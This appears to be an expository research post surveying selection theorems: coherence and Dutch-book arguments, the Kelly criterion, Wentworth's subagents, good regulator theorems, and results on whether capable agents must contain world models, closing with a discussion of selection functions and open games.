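Several well-known results take the context as given and restrict how a system chooses in it. According to *Selection Theorems*, the coherence theorems show that any betting strategy that is not dominated is equivalent to maximising expected utility with probabilities that follow Bayes' rule. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in some.

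Suppose the coffee seller pays 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. She spends £1.10 and gets back £1 whatever the weather, so keeping her money dominates buying both tickets. Such a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book, and it cannot happen to anyone whose betting prices follow the rules of probability.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected, in a comment on Wentworth's post, that coherence arguments need a further assumption, such as a resource that the agent does not value for its own sake. If the seller likes owning tickets, she loses nothing by buying both. Wentworth accepts that the theorems' hidden assumptions are too strong for people. He considers the argument from evolution to expected utility valid, but says the theorems leave out people's internal states, which affect what they prefer. Richens and colleagues add that such a theorem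 may fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, so a successful fit does not show that the agent has learned anything about its environment.

The Kelly criterion is more directly about selection, because it identifies the bettors who end up with the most money. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and bettors can repeatedly stake any fraction of their wealth on heads at even odds. Someone who maximises her expected wealth stakes everything each time. After ten rounds her expected wealth is 6.2 times what she started with, but she has nothing left unless all ten tosses were heads, which has probability 0.006. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of her wealth, which here means staking a fifth of it each time. In the long run her wealth grows by about 2 per cent a round, and with probability 1 she eventually overtakes anyone who always stakes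 a different fraction.

The toy theorem and the Kelly criterion maximise different quantities because the toy theorem's process adds up results across contexts, while Kelly's multiplies them over time. The Kelly result also assumes that bets are independent, that they keep coming and that bettors can stake their winnings again. Where success does not compound in this way, the result gives no reason to expect logarithms. Even where it does, the bettor need not calculate a logarithm, since someone told to stake a fifth of their money each time survives this coin just as well.

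A market of Kelly bettors behaves like a single Bayesian. Suppose two bettors have £50 each, and one gives heads a probability of 0.6 while the other gives it 0.4. Each divides all her money between heads and tails in proportion to her beliefs, so there is £50 on each side. The £100 is then split in proportion to what each bet on the winning side. After heads, they hold £60 and £40, which match the weights Bayes' rule gives to two hypotheses that started out equally likely.

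Wentworth found that other markets need not have a utility function. His subagents argument is that when agents have internal states nobody can bet on, an undominated strategy need only be efficient for several utility functions together. This means that no alternative does better by one of them without doing worse by another.

Two travellers choosing a holiday together illustrate the difference. Both prefer Cork at £300 to Cork at £350, but one likes Ayr best and the other likes it least. They swap their current holiday for another only if neither objects.

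| Keeping leads to | Swapping leads to | The committee |
|---|---|---|
| Ayr | Cork at £350 | keeps Ayr |
| Cork at £350 | Ayr | keeps Cork |

The menu is the same in both rows but the outcome differs, so the committee is not context-independent and does not maximise any utility on outcomes. Yet no sequence of offers can move it from Cork at £300 to Cork at £350, because both members would object to some step. The committee still has a selection function, and the subagents argument only loosens the conditions that function must meet.

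Wentworth proved the version without probabilities and only conjectured the other. The conclusion also becomes empty if there is no limit on the number of members. A committee in which every possible holding is some member's favorite never trades and still counts as efficient.

### Theorems about the map from actions to outcomes

Other theorems concern whether a successful system must contain information about what its actions lead to. According to the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The theorem itself, as *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) states it, is that an optimal regulator that is as simple as possible must be a homomorphic image of the system, roughly a coarse-grained copy. A regulator is optimal here if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

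Suppose a caretaker keeps an office at 20 degrees by setting the heating to high in frost, low in cool weather and off in warm weather. The "model" is the rule assigning a setting to each kind of weather. If the building is so well insulated that one setting works all year, the rule is constant, and that single setting counts as a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that such a regulator must act deterministically. The theorem also assumes that the regulator can see the system's whole state.

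Wentworth's repair, the "gooder regulator theorem", adds a memory. The regulator receives information about the system, stores some of it, and only later learns which task it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that loses nothing useful is equivalent to the Bayesian probabilities of the system's states, given the information. A constant memory now fails on some tasks. The result depends on varied tasks and on pressure to keep the memory small, and a selection process may supply neither.

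*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) changed what it means to have a model. Its agent has internal states, takes actions and receives sensor readings, and need not see its whole environment. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of pairs of agent and environment states such that every pair in R is acceptable and the two systems together never leave R. An observer can then interpret each agent state as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with it.

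For example, suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 18 and 21 degrees. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The sensor reports "cold" at 18, "warm" at 21 and "fine" in between. The thermostat turns the heater on at "cold" and off at "warm", and otherwise leaves it as it is. Then R can pair "on" with 18, 19 and 20, and "off" with 19, 20 and 21. If the heater is on and the next reading is "fine", a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at 19 or 20. The thermostat stays "on", which R still pairs with 18, 19 and 20, so its belief is vaguer but consistent.

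Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as updating beliefs consistently and believing that its goal is met. The theorem assumes only a deterministic setting with discrete time steps. It therefore also covers a doorstop, which has one state and so one unchanging belief. They accept this, and say that the observer chooses the interpretation, including the system's goal. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that engineers should always begin by building a model.

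Moreover, the thermostat's belief is about the room's temperature. The heater's effect on the room is part of the observer's model, and the thermostat does not compare being on with being off before it switches. So the theorem does not give the thermostat a map from actions to outcomes that it could use to choose.

### Reading a world model out of an agent's choices

The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues comes closer to such a map. It covers environments with finitely many states, where each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent sees the state, can get from any state to any other, and receives a goal, such as a sequence of states to reach in order. The goal's depth is the number of steps in the sequence. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best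 possible.

The proof uses goals that force a choice between two bets. Suppose the coffee machine has an unknown probability of clogging after a day's selling. The seller meets its goal by either visiting the harbour first and then seeing at most k clogs in ten days that start with a clean machine, or visiting the market first and then seeing more than k. If the probability is 0.7, there is a 65 per cent chance of more than six clogs and a 38 per cent chance of more than seven. A good agent therefore goes to the market first for k up to 6 and to the harbour first from 7 onwards. Someone who tests it with every k can infer from where it switches that the probability is near 0.7.

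The theorem is that this procedure recovers every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With n = 101 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.07 for a perfect agent and at most 0.1 for an agent that is half as successful as possible. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the bound for a perfect agent is 0.014. This is larger than P itself, so the agent could be wholly ignorant of the event.

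Depth matters because a second theorem in the paper shows that the choices of agents that only pursue immediate results place no useful limit on the probabilities. Such an agent needs only to know which action is more likely to produce the result, not how likely it is.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumption did not hold. The recovered model was still accurate on average, and its error shrank roughly as 1/√n when the agents could handle deeper goals.

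Later work relaxes the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows agents that choose at random, provided δ is below ½. The bound is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two halves of the goal, and then pursues its half perfectly, succeeds half the time. Its failure rate never exceeds ½, yet we learn nothing from its bets. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, let the agent see only part of the state, but assume that someone can restart the environment to question the agent repeatedly.

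Optimality for a single goal reveals much less about the environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that a policy optimal for one reward function contains n log m bits of information about an environment with n states and m actions. The coffee seller, whose machine is either clean or clogged and who can sell or descale, has four possible policies. Knowing which one is best gives two bits, far too few to determine the probabilities of clogging. The paper deliberately leaves out how the agent is built.

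A selection function has a fixed goal and takes varying contexts as input, whereas the agent of Richens and colleagues takes varying goals as input while the environment stays fixed. Their theorem therefore shows that the agent contains information about the map from actions to outcomes, but not what the agent does if that map changes. An earlier result is nearer to the type (A→B)→A because it varies the environment. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt assume that an agent keeps doing well under a large set of changes to its environment, and conclude that it must have learned an approximate causal model.

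Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, presents his results explicitly as selection theorems. He requires good performance only on average over a family of tests, allows random choices and covers agents that see only part of the state. Each test is a bet on whether some event will follow a fixed sequence of actions. Let m be the distance between the event's probability and ½, and w the agent's probability of betting on the wrong side. The agent's regret, the fraction by which it falls short of the best possible success rate, is then

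w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the event has probability 0.9, a regret of 0.1 means the agent bets wrongly about 11 per cent of the time. If the probability is 0.55, the same regret allows it to bet wrongly 55 per cent of the time. Low regret therefore requires the agent to be right about little besides events whose probabilities are far from 0.5.

This leads to Nayebi's theorem about memory. Suppose the coffee machine looks the same whether or not it has clogged, and the seller must bet on whether it will work today. It will work with probability 0.1 if she sold coffee yesterday and 0.9 if she descaled the machine. If her memory does not distinguish these two histories, she makes the same bet in both, and her average regret is at least 0.44 whatever she bets. Any agent with lower regret must remember which of the two happened. The theorem requires only that its memory be in different states after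 the two histories, and many kinds of memory would satisfy this.

Bets of this kind reveal only whether a probability is above or below ½. Nayebi shows that even a perfect bettor can make the same choices in two environments with different probabilities. To recover the values, the agent must choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and the test must be repeated with different lotteries.

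Even exact transition probabilities do not determine how the results of two different actions would have been related on the same occasion. These tests can therefore force an agent to have something like a forecast of type A→ΔB, which gives a distribution for each action, but no amount of this testing can force it to have one of type Δ(A→B), which gives a distribution over whole contexts. The seller who wants to beat a rival at the other pitch needs the second kind, and a process that never scores her against a rival gives her no reason to acquire it.

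The main weakness of Nayebi's theorems is that the tests consist of predictions. A system unsurprisingly must predict well to win bets on predictions, so the theorems' contribution is the exact amounts. Nayebi acknowledges this, writing that no theorem can force an agent to distinguish internal states that the goals never test. He also has to assume that each of the two answers is often right, since otherwise an agent that always gives the same answer could do well.

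### Does selection force the type (A→B)→A?

These results differ in what varies, and in what they require of the systems that do well.

| Result | What varies | What a successful system must have |
|---|---|---|
| coherence theorems | the bets on offer | choices that fit one utility and one set of probabilities |
| Kelly criterion | the results of repeated bets | stakes that maximise average log wealth |
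| subagents | offers and current holdings | choices that are efficient for several utilities |
| Virgo and colleagues | the environment's state | states that an observer can read as consistent beliefs |
| Richens and colleagues | the goal | choices that reveal the transition probabilities |
| Nayebi | the test and the history | a memory that separates histories needing opposite confident bets |

Someone might combine them into an argument that selection forces systems to have the type (A→B)→A:

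1. Selection favours systems that do well in many contexts.
2. No single action does well in many contexts, so a successful system's action must vary with the context.
3. For its action to vary in the right way, a system must hold a map from actions to outcomes.
4. A system that holds such a map and acts well chooses by applying a selection function to it.

Selection favours systems that do well in many contexts only if the process exposes them to many contexts, and only if each context exists before the system chooses. The second condition fails in "Newcomb-like" environments, where the outcome depends on the probabilities with which a system chooses as well as on its action. In these environments, no function p: A→B can be specified independently of the system's own tendencies. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Linda Linsefors described joint work with Caspar Oesterheld and others on how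 learning algorithms behave there, and Wentworth agreed that it counts as a selection theorem.

In the toy environment, no single action does well in many contexts, and constant systems score a quarter of a point less than maximisers. In other environments the gap can be small. If going right leads to 1 and going left to 0 on nine occasions out of ten, and the reverse on the tenth, a system that always goes right averages 0.9. A system that observes the context and maximises averages 1, minus whatever it loses by observing. If that loss is more than 0.1, selection favours the constant system.

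In simple cases, a system can do well without a map. A coffee seller who goes to the station when the sky is grey and to the market when it is blue has the type X→A, where X is the set of skies and A the set of places. She does as well as a maximiser as long as the sky is a reliable sign of the takings. *E. coli* uses a rising sugar concentration in a similar way. The seller would choose the wrong place if the takings were swapped without a change in the sky, but a selection process in which this swap never happens cannot remove her. The evidence for a map is much stronger for agents that succeed at many multi-step goals, where the results of Richens, Cifuentes and Nayebi apply.

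Even there, the map is something an outsider can compute from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A large enough list of goals and actions would pass their tests, and their procedure would recover the transition probabilities from the list. So none of these theorems shows that an agent with a map uses it to choose, which is the last step of the argument. That step would follow from a premise that penalizes large lists heavily enough to rule them out, and the toy example suggests that such a premise has to specify the penalty for using memory and computation.

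One could read the conclusion more weakly, as a claim that the system's behaviour is a function from contexts to actions. The argument then succeeds, but only because almost any system's behaviour has this type, including that of the constant systems that selection removed in the toy theorem.

### A theorem in terms of selection functions or open games

None of these theorems is stated in terms of selection functions or open games. I know of no published theorem that is, though one may exist under another name. *riffing on the agent type* proposes a type signature, not a theorem. The closest link between the two fields is Capucci, who proved the good regulator theorem for embodied agents with three others. The paper containing that proof draws agents and environments in the same kind of diagram as open games, but it describes them as machines with states and doesn't use selection functions.

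The vocabulary can express such a theorem. In its terms, the general toy theorem is that the survivors are the selection functions that, on the contexts that occur, are contained in argmax in the sense defined in approximate game theory. Parametrised optics can also express most of what a selection theorem needs. The arena describes the environment, the reward on the top ports is the score, and an optimiser attached to those ports is the selection process. An adapter records which unit the process scores. In the prisoner's dilemma, defectors do best if the process scores each robot separately, and cooperating pairs do best if it scores pairs by their total.

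The conclusion is harder to express because these diagrams represent a list and a search with the same behaviour as the same box. A theorem about structure would require dividing the box into smaller ones, for instance one that forecasts and one that chooses, and then proving that every successful system decomposes this way, but lists are the obvious counterexamples.

Selection functions can, however, support conclusions about behaviour among rivals that payoffs alone cannot. Suppose firms play the entry game in many markets, some incumbents maximise their payoff while others minimise it, and entrants can tell which kind they face. Maximisers would accommodate, so entrants come in and the maximisers get 1. Minimisers would fight, so entrants stay out and the minimisers get 2. Selection on the incumbents' payoffs then removes the maximisers.

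If entrants cannot tell the two kinds apart and fewer than half of the incumbents would fight, entrants come in everywhere. Maximisers then get 1 and minimisers get −1, so selection removes the minimisers instead. The payoffs are the same in both versions, and what survives depends on whether entrants can observe an incumbent's selection function. In the version where minimisers survive, they never fight. The willingness to fight that saved them appears only in the best-response part of the open game, as the reply to a move that no entrant makes against them.
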